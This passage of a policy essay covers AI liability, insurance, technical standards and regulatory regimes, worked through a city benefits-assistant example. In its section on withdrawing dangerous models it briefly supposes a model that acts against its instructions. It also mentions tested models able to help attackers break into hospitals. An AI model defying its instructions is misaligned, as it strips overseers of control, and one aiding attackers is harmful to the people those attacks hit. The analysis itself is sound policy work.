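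Complying with a code usually helps a defendant but does not rule out liability, because codes set a minimum and a reasonable builder sometimes does more. Similarly, under the EU directive, a maker who complied with the law escapes liability only if obeying it caused the defect, which is much rarer than a defect in a product that met every legal requirement.

The main American exception is for the riskiest medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's premarket approval. This protection usually does not cover devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices have used. That division is reasonable because 510(k) review is much lighter. A legislature that offered AI companies legal protection for following a code would need to be sure that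 the code was demanding and up to date.

### Three providers and a $10 million loss

Suppose an insurer sends each claim to whichever of three companies' models is cheapest at that moment, keeps no record of which one it used, and later goes bankrupt. It has refused 20,000 valid claims worth $500 each, a total of $10 million. A regulator sues the three companies on behalf of the policyholders. Company A has 50% of the market, B has 30% and C has 20%.

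Ordinary rules give the policyholders nothing, because nobody can show which company's model made which mistake. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later the daughters could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The court let them collect from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

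| Rule | What the providers pay | What policyholders receive | If C is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of cause | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Division by market share | A $5m, B $3m, C $2m | $10m | $8m |
| Joint liability | Any one pays $10m, then recovers the others' shares | $10m | $10m, of which A bears $6.25m and B $3.75m |
| Utility-style limit | Nothing, or a small refund to the insurer | Nothing | Nothing |

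The choice between market-share liability and joint liability determines who bears the loss if a provider cannot pay. Joint liability protects the policyholders, but a company that can pay may have to cover the mistakes of one that can't.

Dividing damages by market share is fair only if the products are equally dangerous. The DES manufacturers sold the same drug, but AI models have different error rates. If C's model makes four times as many errors per claim as the others, C causes half of the loss, or $5 million, but pays only $2 million. A company could win customers with a cheap, error-prone model and leave its rivals to pay most of the damages. American courts have rarely extended the rule beyond DES, partly because other products vary more. For AI, a court could adjust the shares if a regulator had tested each model's error rate on similar claims.

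It would be better to prevent the problem by logging which model handles each claim, which costs very little. The loss is untraceable only because the insurer kept no such log.

### Whether insurers will cover AI

A victim who wins in court collects nothing if the defendant has no money, so governments often require people who do risky things, such as driving, to buy insurance. Some insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover starting in January 2026. By July, Claims Journal was reporting growing interest in AI exclusions. Tran notes that other insurers are testing policies specifically for chatbots' mistakes, whose victims are easy to identify and whose losses are easy to count.

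Insurers' main difficulty is that many customers may lose money at once. An insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year, would expect to pay out $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $130 million in a year, so it needs about $30 million in reserve. If investors want 8% a year for tying up that money, each customer pays another $240 a year.

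If all 10,000 customers instead use one model, which fails for everyone once in a hundred years, the average loss is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the bad year. It needs $9.9 billion in reserve, which at 8% adds $79,200 to each customer's bill and raises the price of the same cover from $10,240 to $89,200. Real failures would fall somewhere between these extremes.

The insurer can avoid that price by capping its total payment for any one event, but this leaves customers short when losses are largest. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. To price such risks, insurers need to know which customers depend on the same model. They could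 learn this from the register of AI suppliers suggested earlier, if the regulator shared it.

Nuclear power offers one way to cover losses that are too large for ordinary insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. Operators keep most of this money until an accident, so the pool is cheap to maintain. They also have a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. If losses exceed the limit, Congress decides what to do, and victims have no guarantee of full payment.

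The companies that train the most powerful AI models could form a similar pool. If five companies each pledged $2 billion, it would provide $10 billion. The pool would suit a disaster that started with one company, such as a much worse version of the Hugging Face attack. It would be less suitable for a mistake common to all five companies' models, because every member would face claims at the same time, whereas a nuclear accident leaves most contributors' plants unharmed.

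Tran expects that governments will have to back insurers for the largest losses, as some do for nuclear accidents, but asks what would justify it. Vaccines and low-carbon energy benefit the public in ways that private AI services may not, and a free guarantee would be a subsidy. A government could instead charge each developer a fee for the guarantee that rises with the number of hospitals, banks and insurers that depend on its model.

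## Standards: who writes them and how they are kept up to date

A court deciding whether an AI company was careless and an underwriter pricing its insurance both need something to compare the company's conduct with. In most industries, they can use technical standards, which are written rules that specialists agree on in advance. Private bodies write many of these rules, and governments then give them legal force.

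### Handrails and refused claims

Most American building codes follow the International Building Code, which requires a handrail to be 34 to 38 inches above the stairs and to withstand a load of 200 pounds. The height rule is a design standard, which tells the builder what to do. The load rule is a performance standard, which sets a result and lets the builder choose how to achieve it. Design standards are easy to check but can rule out better ideas. Performance standards leave room for new methods, but they work only if everyone accepts the same test, as they do for a 200-pound load.

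For claims software, a design standard might require a person to read every refusal before the insurer sends it. An inspector can check that someone read it, though perhaps not how carefully. A performance standard might require the software to wrongly refuse no more than 1% of claims. Suppose one panel of reviewers rechecks 10,000 claims and finds 80 wrong refusals. A second panel reviews the same files but thinks the insurer should have asked customers for missing papers, so it finds 130. The software passes with the first panel and fails with the second.

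Agreeing on a test can take decades. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's requirements for drug trials developed alongside pharmacology. They add that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced the agency's idea of testing in phases. AI has few comparable methods to borrow. A company can also cheat on a test that everyone accepts. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

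### Four ways to write a standard

The table compares four systems that give standards legal force.

| System | Who drafts | Who votes | Who approves | How long a revision takes | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standards | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National standards bodies | The European Commission | Review due at least every five years; the first AI standard took a year from public comment to approval | Nothing directly, but breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules can cost 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
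| US electricity reliability standards | Industry experts | Power companies, customers and officials | The industry body's board, then a federal regulator | From eight months to more than ten years | Over $1.5 million per violation per day |
| US pollution limits based on the best technology | Staff of the EPA | Nobody | The head of the EPA | Review due every eight years for toxic air pollutants, and often late | Over $120,000 a day for air pollution |
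| Model building codes | Anyone can propose a change | Mostly public officials | Each state or city | A new edition every three years, then local adoption | A refused permit, an order to stop work or a fine |

The European Commission asks private standards organisations to turn a law's general requirements into technical detail. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission cites the standards it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that officials have to prove it broke the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies can show that they comply in other ways, but few will want the extra work and risk. In *European AI Standards*, a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call these standards the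 cornerstone of efficient compliance.

American electricity reliability standards became compulsory after a blackout on 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that an Ohio power company had let trees grow into its lines, contrary to the voluntary rules of the industry's reliability body, NERC. Congress acted in 2005 to make such rules binding, and NERC now writes them under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A draft normally needs a two-thirds vote, weighted so that no one part of the industry can outvote the rest. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem, but cannot write standards itself. In 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and ordered changes to 56 of the 83.

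The speed of this system depends heavily on FERC. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to write a physical security standard within 90 days, and approved the standard that November. A cold-weather standard took much longer. After power stations froze in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended better preparation, but the industry settled for voluntary guidance. Another Texas storm cut power to more than four million homes in February 2021, and a compulsory standard took effect in 2023.

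Some environmental limits are based on what the cleanest companies already achieve. For toxic air pollutants, the EPA's limit for existing plants in a large industry must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants. New plants must match the best existing one. Companies can use any equipment that meets the limit.

If a regulator applied this method to 50 insurers, the best 12% would be six companies. Suppose they wrongly refuse 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 0.9% of claims. The limit for all existing insurers would be the average, 0.7%, and new ones would have to match the best, 0.5%. Officials would not have to guess what is possible, because some insurers already achieve these rates. But an insurer that paid every claim, including fraudulent ones, would have no wrongful refusals and would lower the limit. The regulator would therefore have to count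 wrong payments too, and allow for insurers whose claims are unusually simple.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched US agencies for possible models for regulating advanced AI. The EPA scored twice as high as the next agency, and its highest-scoring rules were those containing its limits on toxic air pollution. The scores depend partly on how often certain words appear in regulations, so they help identify what to study but are weak evidence of whether the rules work. The EPA can be extremely slow to revise its standards. It set limits on power stations' wastewater in 1982 and did not revise them until 2015.

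The International Code Council, a private body, publishes the model building codes. Builders and manufacturers can argue for changes, but public officials such as building inspectors cast the final votes on most of the codes. A new edition takes effect only when a state or city adopts it, often with amendments, and some places are several editions behind. Local adoption lets a city in an earthquake zone set stricter rules than its neighbours. If states adopted an AI code the same way, an insurer working in all 50 could face 50 versions, which would be expensive to follow.

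### Where AI standards stood in December 2026

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

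In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to develop standards faster. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public consultation, the two organisations could skip the final vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called this exceptional and temporary.

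One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning how an AI provider organises its work to comply with the Act. National bodies consulted on it from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

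The other standards are still in development. The draft on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was due to go out for comment in February 2025. The committee submitted it in May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. The German consultation on risk management ended only on 11 November 2026. A company preparing for the high-risk rules, now postponed to December 2027, so far has a standard for its management but not for the accuracy of its product.

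General-purpose models, which change fastest, have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

International bodies have been faster. By July 2026 the international committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government published by Portail Qualité. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI. Private auditors certify companies against it, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for the auditors. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not stand in for the European quality standard because the two treat risk differently. Ordinary risk management deals with threats to the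 company, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people. An insurer could therefore be correctly certified as managing its AI well even if it wrongly refuses many claims.

American work on AI testing has mostly produced guidance rather than binding standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. In 2025 it started a pilot to save time, in which its staff write draft standards from public comments and a private standards body finishes them. CAISI, the government's evaluation body, is part of NIST. The White House's benchmark for cyberattacks is closer to a performance standard, but it is classified.

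### Private regulators and paid evaluators

Some proposals would let private bodies enforce the rules as well as write them. One precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal regulator approves the authority's rules. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than a government agency can, and its members would know the technology.

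Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license several competing private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. Governments would set the results they wanted and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients didn't achieve them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was a milder version. Its original text would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against some injury lawsuits.

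Competition could make such regulators quicker and cheaper, but it could also make them lenient, since the companies choose whom to hire. The government's threat to withdraw a regulator's licence is supposed to prevent that, but it works only if the government can measure results, which requires agreed tests that AI mostly lacks.

Self-regulation has a mixed record. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. Safety improved greatly afterwards, although federal regulators also tightened their rules. The chemical industry started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members, who faced no serious penalties under the programme at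 the time, were cutting pollution more slowly than non-members.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which some plants had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. A regulator would be able to apply this lesson cheaply to the independent verifiers in the MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills by collecting a fee from the developer and picking the verifier itself.

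### Keeping up with the models

OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 between March and late June 2026. A developer that releases a new model every three months will release four in the year that EN 18286 took to get from consultation to legal effect, 12 in a three-year building code cycle, and 32 in the eight years between the EPA's reviews.

One remedy is to write standards about process, as EN 18286 does. Rules on who must approve an update, or how a company handles complaints, can outlast many models because they don't mention any particular technology. But a careful process can still produce a bad product. According to Euronews (2025), Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee, said that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome, and that a CE mark won't guarantee that a system is unbiased. The Commission seems to share some of this concern. Under its checklist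 for reviewing standards, requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. EN 18286, the first AI standard, is an exception because the Act requires a quality management system.

Another remedy is to update the numbers automatically. A regulator could recalculate the 0.7% limit every year from insurers' latest results, without a new round of drafting. The regulator should only let the limit tighten, because otherwise a year in which every insurer bought the same bad model would loosen the rule for all of them. Test questions also need replacing, because they can end up in the training data for the next model. A testing body could change the questions every quarter and keep the same pass mark, provided it checked that the new set was equally hard.

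Automatic updates raise a legal problem when a private body controls them. A city that adopts "the current edition" of a code is agreeing to rules nobody has written yet, so legislatures usually adopt a dated edition. The European Commission likewise reviews each new version of a harmonised standard before citing it. Private drafting is acceptable largely because of these checks, so it would be better to automate the arithmetic and the choice of test questions than decisions about what to require.

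If a standard expired after two years, its drafters would have to review it rather than leave it alone, as the EPA did with power stations. But the European committee has missed two deadlines, and a lapse would hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. It would be safer to let an old standard keep covering existing systems but withdraw the presumption of conformity from new ones. The regulator also needs a replacement ready. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission has said it doesn't plan to use this power yet, but it may reconsider if the finished standards fall short.

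FERC's 90-day order suggests that a firm deadline can do more than either device, at least when the problem is narrow and the industry already knows how to fix it. A standard for fencing a substation is much easier to write than one for testing whether a hiring tool is fair.

### Who sits on the committee

Companies have an interest in writing the rules they must follow. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other technology companies of pushing for light standards that would undermine the AI Act. The campaign group found that corporate experts made up 56% of national AI committee members in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands, Euronews reported.

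The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Commission replied by citing a survey of the European committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two sets of figures cover different committees, so both may be right. But outsiders can't check either count, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Consultants counted as independent may also have clients whose names nobody has to disclose.

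The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical knowledge and that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would shut out every company that makes AI systems. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to hide who employs the participants. The EU funds some balance through grants for work on all kinds of standards, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumers' organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, but large companies can easily spend more.

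The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

Industry can still influence standards when officials have the final vote. In 2019 the *New York Times* revealed that the International Code Council had secretly promised American home builders four of the 11 seats on committees that review its residential codes. The officials' vote was a partial safeguard. That year city officials turned out in large numbers and passed stricter energy-saving rules. The Council then moved its energy code to a committee process in which officials no longer had the final vote.

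Another complaint is that people may have to pay to read rules that bind them, because standards bodies earn much of their income from sales. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft on AI risk management, although national bodies often let people read drafts online during consultations. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose AI standards once it has cited them, but not drafts or minutes. By the time it cites a standard, the committee has already made the choices that a trade union or patients' group might have wanted to contest. The standards bodies reply that free access would remove the money that pays for their work. Governments could replace that income at a modest cost compared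 with what companies spend on compliance.

Some of those choices are not technical, and Cohen argues that the shared standards that infrastructure relies on raise political questions. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the European risk draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The seller of the hiring tool would therefore decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are tolerable, and could then gain a presumption of conformity by keeping to its own figure.

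The drafters can reasonably argue that their standard covers everything from exam marking to power grids, and that no single limit could suit every use. Legislators could instead set the limit for each use themselves and leave the experts to agree on how to count wrong refusals.

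## Which regime fits which part of an AI service

Suppose a city hires a contractor to build an assistant that helps residents apply for food, rent and childcare benefits. The contractor builds it on a commercial general-purpose model that runs in a private company's cloud. The assistant asks residents questions, reads their documents and recommends that a clerk in one of the city's 12 benefits offices approve or refuse the application. About 200,000 residents use it, including the warehouse worker, who has lost shifts because of her broken wrist and needs help with her rent.

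### Four ways the assistant could fail

In the first year, outside testers find that the model can help someone break into a hospital's computers. Nobody at the city has noticed, because the assistant still works well. Only a regulator who tests what models can do would look for this danger, ideally before release. A national government can also act quickly after release. Anthropic received the June 2026 order about its two most advanced models at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it had to disable them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, even inside the United States, so a city could not have kept an assistant running on them for all its residents.

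In another year, the provider triples its price or stops selling to the contractor. Suppose residents hold a million conversations a year, each using 20,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the model costs $100,000 a year, so tripling the price adds $200,000, which a large city could pay while it looked for another supplier. Losing the service would hurt much more, and it could happen quickly. The coding company Windsurf had only five days' notice when Anthropic cut off its access. A utility regulator could order the provider to keep selling during the dispute if the law already imposed a duty to serve. Without such a duty, the contractor can rely only on its contract with the provider, and the city has no contract with the provider.

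Thirty public agencies in the region may also use assistants built on the same model. Suppose the model wrongly treats one good month's wages as regular income and so recommends refusing people who work irregular shifts. The city denies the warehouse worker rent assistance, the county denies her food assistance and the state denies her a childcare subsidy. Each agency sees only a few extra refusals. Somebody would have to compare the records of all thirty to find the pattern, as an environmental regulator compares readings from many places. No American agency has that job for benefits software, and checking enough cases would take months.

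The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how slowly such errors can come to light, even inside one agency. Frimpong (2026) recounts in *AI Debris* that the Dutch tax authority used self-learning software from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud, with dual nationality as a risk factor. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Harsh rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the harm, so more accurate software alone would not have prevented it.

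Finally, one of the 12 offices installs the assistant badly. Its scanner cuts off the second page of payslips, and the assistant treats the missing figures as undeclared income. An inspector who spent a morning there, as a building inspector might, would probably notice, and the manager could replace the scanner that week. A national regulator testing the model would find nothing wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar problem with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's own tests but did much worse in hospitals.

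Local faults can last a long time when nobody has both the job of finding them and the power to order a repair. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. In March 2024, journalists reported that it was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city removed it almost two years later, after a new mayor looked for savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

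In the meantime, city auditors had tested the chatbot and asked it the same question about business rubbish twice. It apologized the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. The office that ran it claimed more than 95% accuracy, but it had calculated this from only the questions it recorded, not all the questions people asked. The auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

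### Matching the regime to the harm

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* explains that rules that apply before harm occurs suit harms that are irreversible or that spread faster than officials can respond. Regulators can also supervise a concentrated industry more easily, because they have fewer companies to watch. But rules for chips or models are blunt, because officials don't know how people will use the chips or models. The table applies these points to the benefits assistant.

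| Condition | Regime it favours | Failure in the benefits case | Who could act | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm that nobody can reverse | Approval | The model can help attackers | A national regulator with power over the model's maker | Weeks of testing before release, or hours to withdraw it |
| Few suppliers, and customers who cannot switch quickly | Public utility | The provider cuts off or reprices the service | A regulator who can order continued supply | Days for a temporary order, months for a price dispute |
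| Small harms that accumulate across organisations | Environmental | Thirty agencies refuse the same people | A body that can compare all their records | Months or years |
| Harm that depends on the local setting | Planning and building | One office's scanner cuts off payslips | A city inspector or auditor | Days, once somebody visits |

In the AI stack, approval suits the few most dangerous models, and utility rules suit cloud computing, where customers find it hardest to leave their provider. Inspections suit each place that uses an application. Environmental methods apply to the combined effect of many applications, so they don't belong to any single layer.

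The regime that fits part of a service can change over time. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, treats AI as infrastructure only once people would struggle to replace it. The assistant would fail that test in its first month, when the old paper forms were still available, but might pass three years later, after most of the experienced clerks had left. A regulator should therefore add continuity duties as dependence grows, instead of deciding them once at launch.

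A single fault can also meet several conditions. If all 12 offices had bought the same scanner, an inspector who visited one of them would have found a problem affecting the whole city, and she would need somewhere to report it.

### When safety and continuity conflict

The hardest conflict comes when testers find a dangerous capability in a model that a city already depends on, because an approval regulator would want to switch the model off at once, while a utility regulator would want to keep the assistant that uses it running.

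Suppose the assistant handles 400 applications every working day and the city has kept ten clerks. If each clerk works seven hours a day and needs half an hour per application without the assistant, the ten can process 140 a day, so the backlog grows by 260 a day. A gap as long as the one in June 2026, about 12 working days, would leave about 3,100 applications waiting, some of them from people about to lose their homes.

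American electricity law has already dealt with this kind of conflict. In an emergency, the Department of Energy can order a power plant to keep running, and an owner who obeyed could once be punished for breaking pollution limits. In 2012, the US House of Representatives' *House Report 112-586* proposed a bill to fix this. Congress changed the law in 2015, putting reliable electricity ahead of environmental rules during emergencies but limiting the orders to 90 days at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains.

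The department has repeatedly renewed these orders. Renewals kept two coal-fired units at Yorktown, Virginia, running for almost two years, according to the law firm Sidley. The department used the power in response to 20 events between 2000 and June 2025. It has issued more than 40 orders since May 2025, according to POWER's *DOE has issued more than 40 Section 202(c) emergency orders*. One of them stopped a Michigan coal plant from closing, and *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes lawsuits over who should pay for keeping it open.

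A city that depended on a dangerous model would have the same reason to ask for another 90 days, and then another. The risk would also be harder to estimate than the harm from a coal plant's extra smoke. So for the most severe dangers, the safety order should prevail, and continuity rules should make the model's withdrawal less disruptive.

Regulators can often withdraw a product in stages. In June 2024 the US government announced a ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). According to the National Law Review, Kaspersky could not make new sales after 20 July, but could send existing customers updates until 29 September so that they had time to find alternatives.

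*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four similar options for AI companies: limiting how heavily customers can use a model, suspending one customer, retiring a version on a published date and shutting down the whole service. In the benefits case, the regulator could end public access to the model at once but let the contractor keep using it for 90 days. During that time the assistant would accept only answers to fixed questions, and only clerks would see its recommendations, so an attacker posing as a resident could not use it to get hacking advice. Letting the contractor continue would be reckless if the danger came from the model acting against its instructions, because a trustworthy customer would offer little protection against that.

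Notice helps only if customers act on it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open-source projects that had to replace models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and estimated that 82% of the replacements came after the old model had shut down. For three Claude models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, 86% to 98% of replacements were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it was closing a service for building assistants, only 13% were late, though that service took more work to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan. Some late replacements did no harm, since reviewers classed only 40% of those they checked as repairs to a live product.

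Some applications failed without anyone noticing. One program for identifying dogs called every dog a golden retriever after its model disappeared. A benefits assistant that failed the same way might tell every applicant that they didn't qualify.

A backup model would help, but the contractor would have to practise using it. In Kim's study, only 3% of replacements were in software that already had a layer for switching between models, and those projects were about as likely to be late as the rest. The city could require the contractor to run the assistant on a second company's model twice a year and have staff recheck 1,000 of its recommendations. The rechecking would cost about $15,000 each time, at 20 minutes per recommendation and $45 an hour. The rehearsals would also let clerks and residents get used to the other model, since the habits people develop with one model may not carry over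 to its replacement, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out.

Withdrawing the software doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. In the Dutch case, youth protection services took more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong's proposed checklist for retiring AI systems includes preserving the record of their decisions, reviewing incidents, letting people contest the results and naming someone responsible for the repairs. A regulator who withdrew the city's model should therefore order the contractor to keep its logs, and the provider should keep a copy of the model that only investigators can use.

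Approval can also conflict with environmental methods. If the cost of testing left only three approved models on the market, thirty agencies would have to share them, and a regulator who wanted the agencies to make different mistakes would have few other models to offer them.

### Regulating inputs or preparing for failure

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that regulation should focus much less on what AI products do and more on the companies that develop AI and on who controls the data, computing and models it depends on. The same abilities can make a model both a good tutor and a useful helper for criminals, he argues, but product rules count the harms without weighing the benefits. Liability law, for example, doesn't excuse a company for injuring one person because its software helped many others. Product rules also miss models that companies use only internally,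 and harms that build up as many products spread. Leicht gives the example of smartphones, which some people blame for teenagers' worsening mental health although no single phone or app caused it.

Input rules are a strong answer to the dangerous capability, because a regulator could watch a few developers from the start of training. The Institute for Law & AI adds that chips are easy to count and that few companies make them. But Leicht accepts that his approach would leave some preventable harms in place. In the benefits case, those harms would include the damaged payslips and the shared refusals, because neither depends on who owns the chips. He is right that product tests miss harms that accumulate, but input rules don't measure them either.

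A different answer is to assume some failures will get through and prepare for them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. They would reform institutions as well as protect them. For example, they respond to the objection that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed drugs by asking how to make the trials faster. A city that followed this advice might simplify its benefits rules before automating them, and keep enough clerks to handle urgent cases by hand.

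In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue for starting early, warning that changing course on AI will become very expensive once it is built into critical services. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

Resilience would limit the damage from all four failures in the benefits case, but it would prevent few of them. A hospital with good security can survive an attack that a dangerous model made easier. Resilience is also easy to cut from a budget. New York's mayor ended the chatbot while trying to close a $12 billion budget gap, and the next mayor facing such a gap might see ten spare clerks as an obvious saving.

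### Existing regulators or a new agency

Many critics of AI-specific law would rely on the agencies that already oversee each field. Government benefits are a good test of this idea, because existing officials have powers and records that a new AI agency would take years to acquire. American states must recheck a sample of refused food assistance applications every month, and refused applicants can demand a hearing. These checks could reveal an office where an AI system was badly installed, and perhaps a mistake common to several food assistance offices. They probably wouldn't reveal that the same people were also losing help with rent and childcare.

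A benefits agency could not make a cloud company treat its customers fairly. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) would therefore choose a familiar legal tool for each layer of the AI stack.

The New York audit shows that existing officials lack the power to order repairs, even when they have enough skill to find the faults. For six months, auditors asked the office that ran the chatbot and its wider project for planning documents, and they never got adequate ones. The office also disagreed with all seven of their recommendations.

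In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) calls for a new federal agency with that kind of power. It would probably have five members, and it could investigate companies, write rules, fine offenders and issue emergency orders. He is unsure whether it should license AI and whether AI companies should fund it. He would prefer it to be independent of the president but thinks the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible. The president could promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though nobody could enforce this.

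Ramzanali and Lenhart, who also want a single expert agency, doubt some AI executives' suggestion that an industry body could do the job alone. The body that polices American stockbrokers works only because Congress wrote the securities laws and a government agency supervises it.

A single agency could test the model, deal with the supply dispute and collect records from all thirty benefits agencies. It would reduce conflicts between regulators, since one set of commissioners could decide how to balance safety against continuity. But a president who could dismiss them would have great influence over both safety and continuity decisions. Without local branches, the agency would be unlikely to hear about a broken scanner in one office.

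| Answer | Staff | Data access | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate inputs | Model testers and security specialists | Developers' test results and records of chips and large training runs | To inspect developers and stop a training run or release |
| Build resilience | Clerks, trainers and appeals staff in every agency | Results of rehearsals and of appeals | Few new ones, but protected budgets |
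| Use existing regulators | AI specialists in dozens of agencies | Contractors' and providers' logs, besides agencies' own files | To inspect contractors' systems and order repairs |
| Create one agency | Probably thousands of people | All of these records, linked across agencies | To make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders |

The staffing gap is largest for the new agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Sunstein's first example of an existing agency, had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversees fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material. CAISI's current budget would pay for perhaps 60 people at $250,000 each.

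These regimes work better together. A national regulator could test the few most dangerous models and set continuity rules for the cloud. Benefits agencies could handle refusals and be required to report their error rates for each model to the regulator. City auditors could inspect the offices if a law let them order repairs. Congress would still have to decide in advance whose order prevails when the regulator withdraws a model that benefits agencies need.

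A city can do some of this through its contract without waiting for Congress. It can require logs, a rehearsed backup and the right to inspect the contractor's system. It will have more trouble getting a year's notice before a provider retires its model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, so no contractor can safely promise a city more. Longer notice would have to come from the providers or be required by law.
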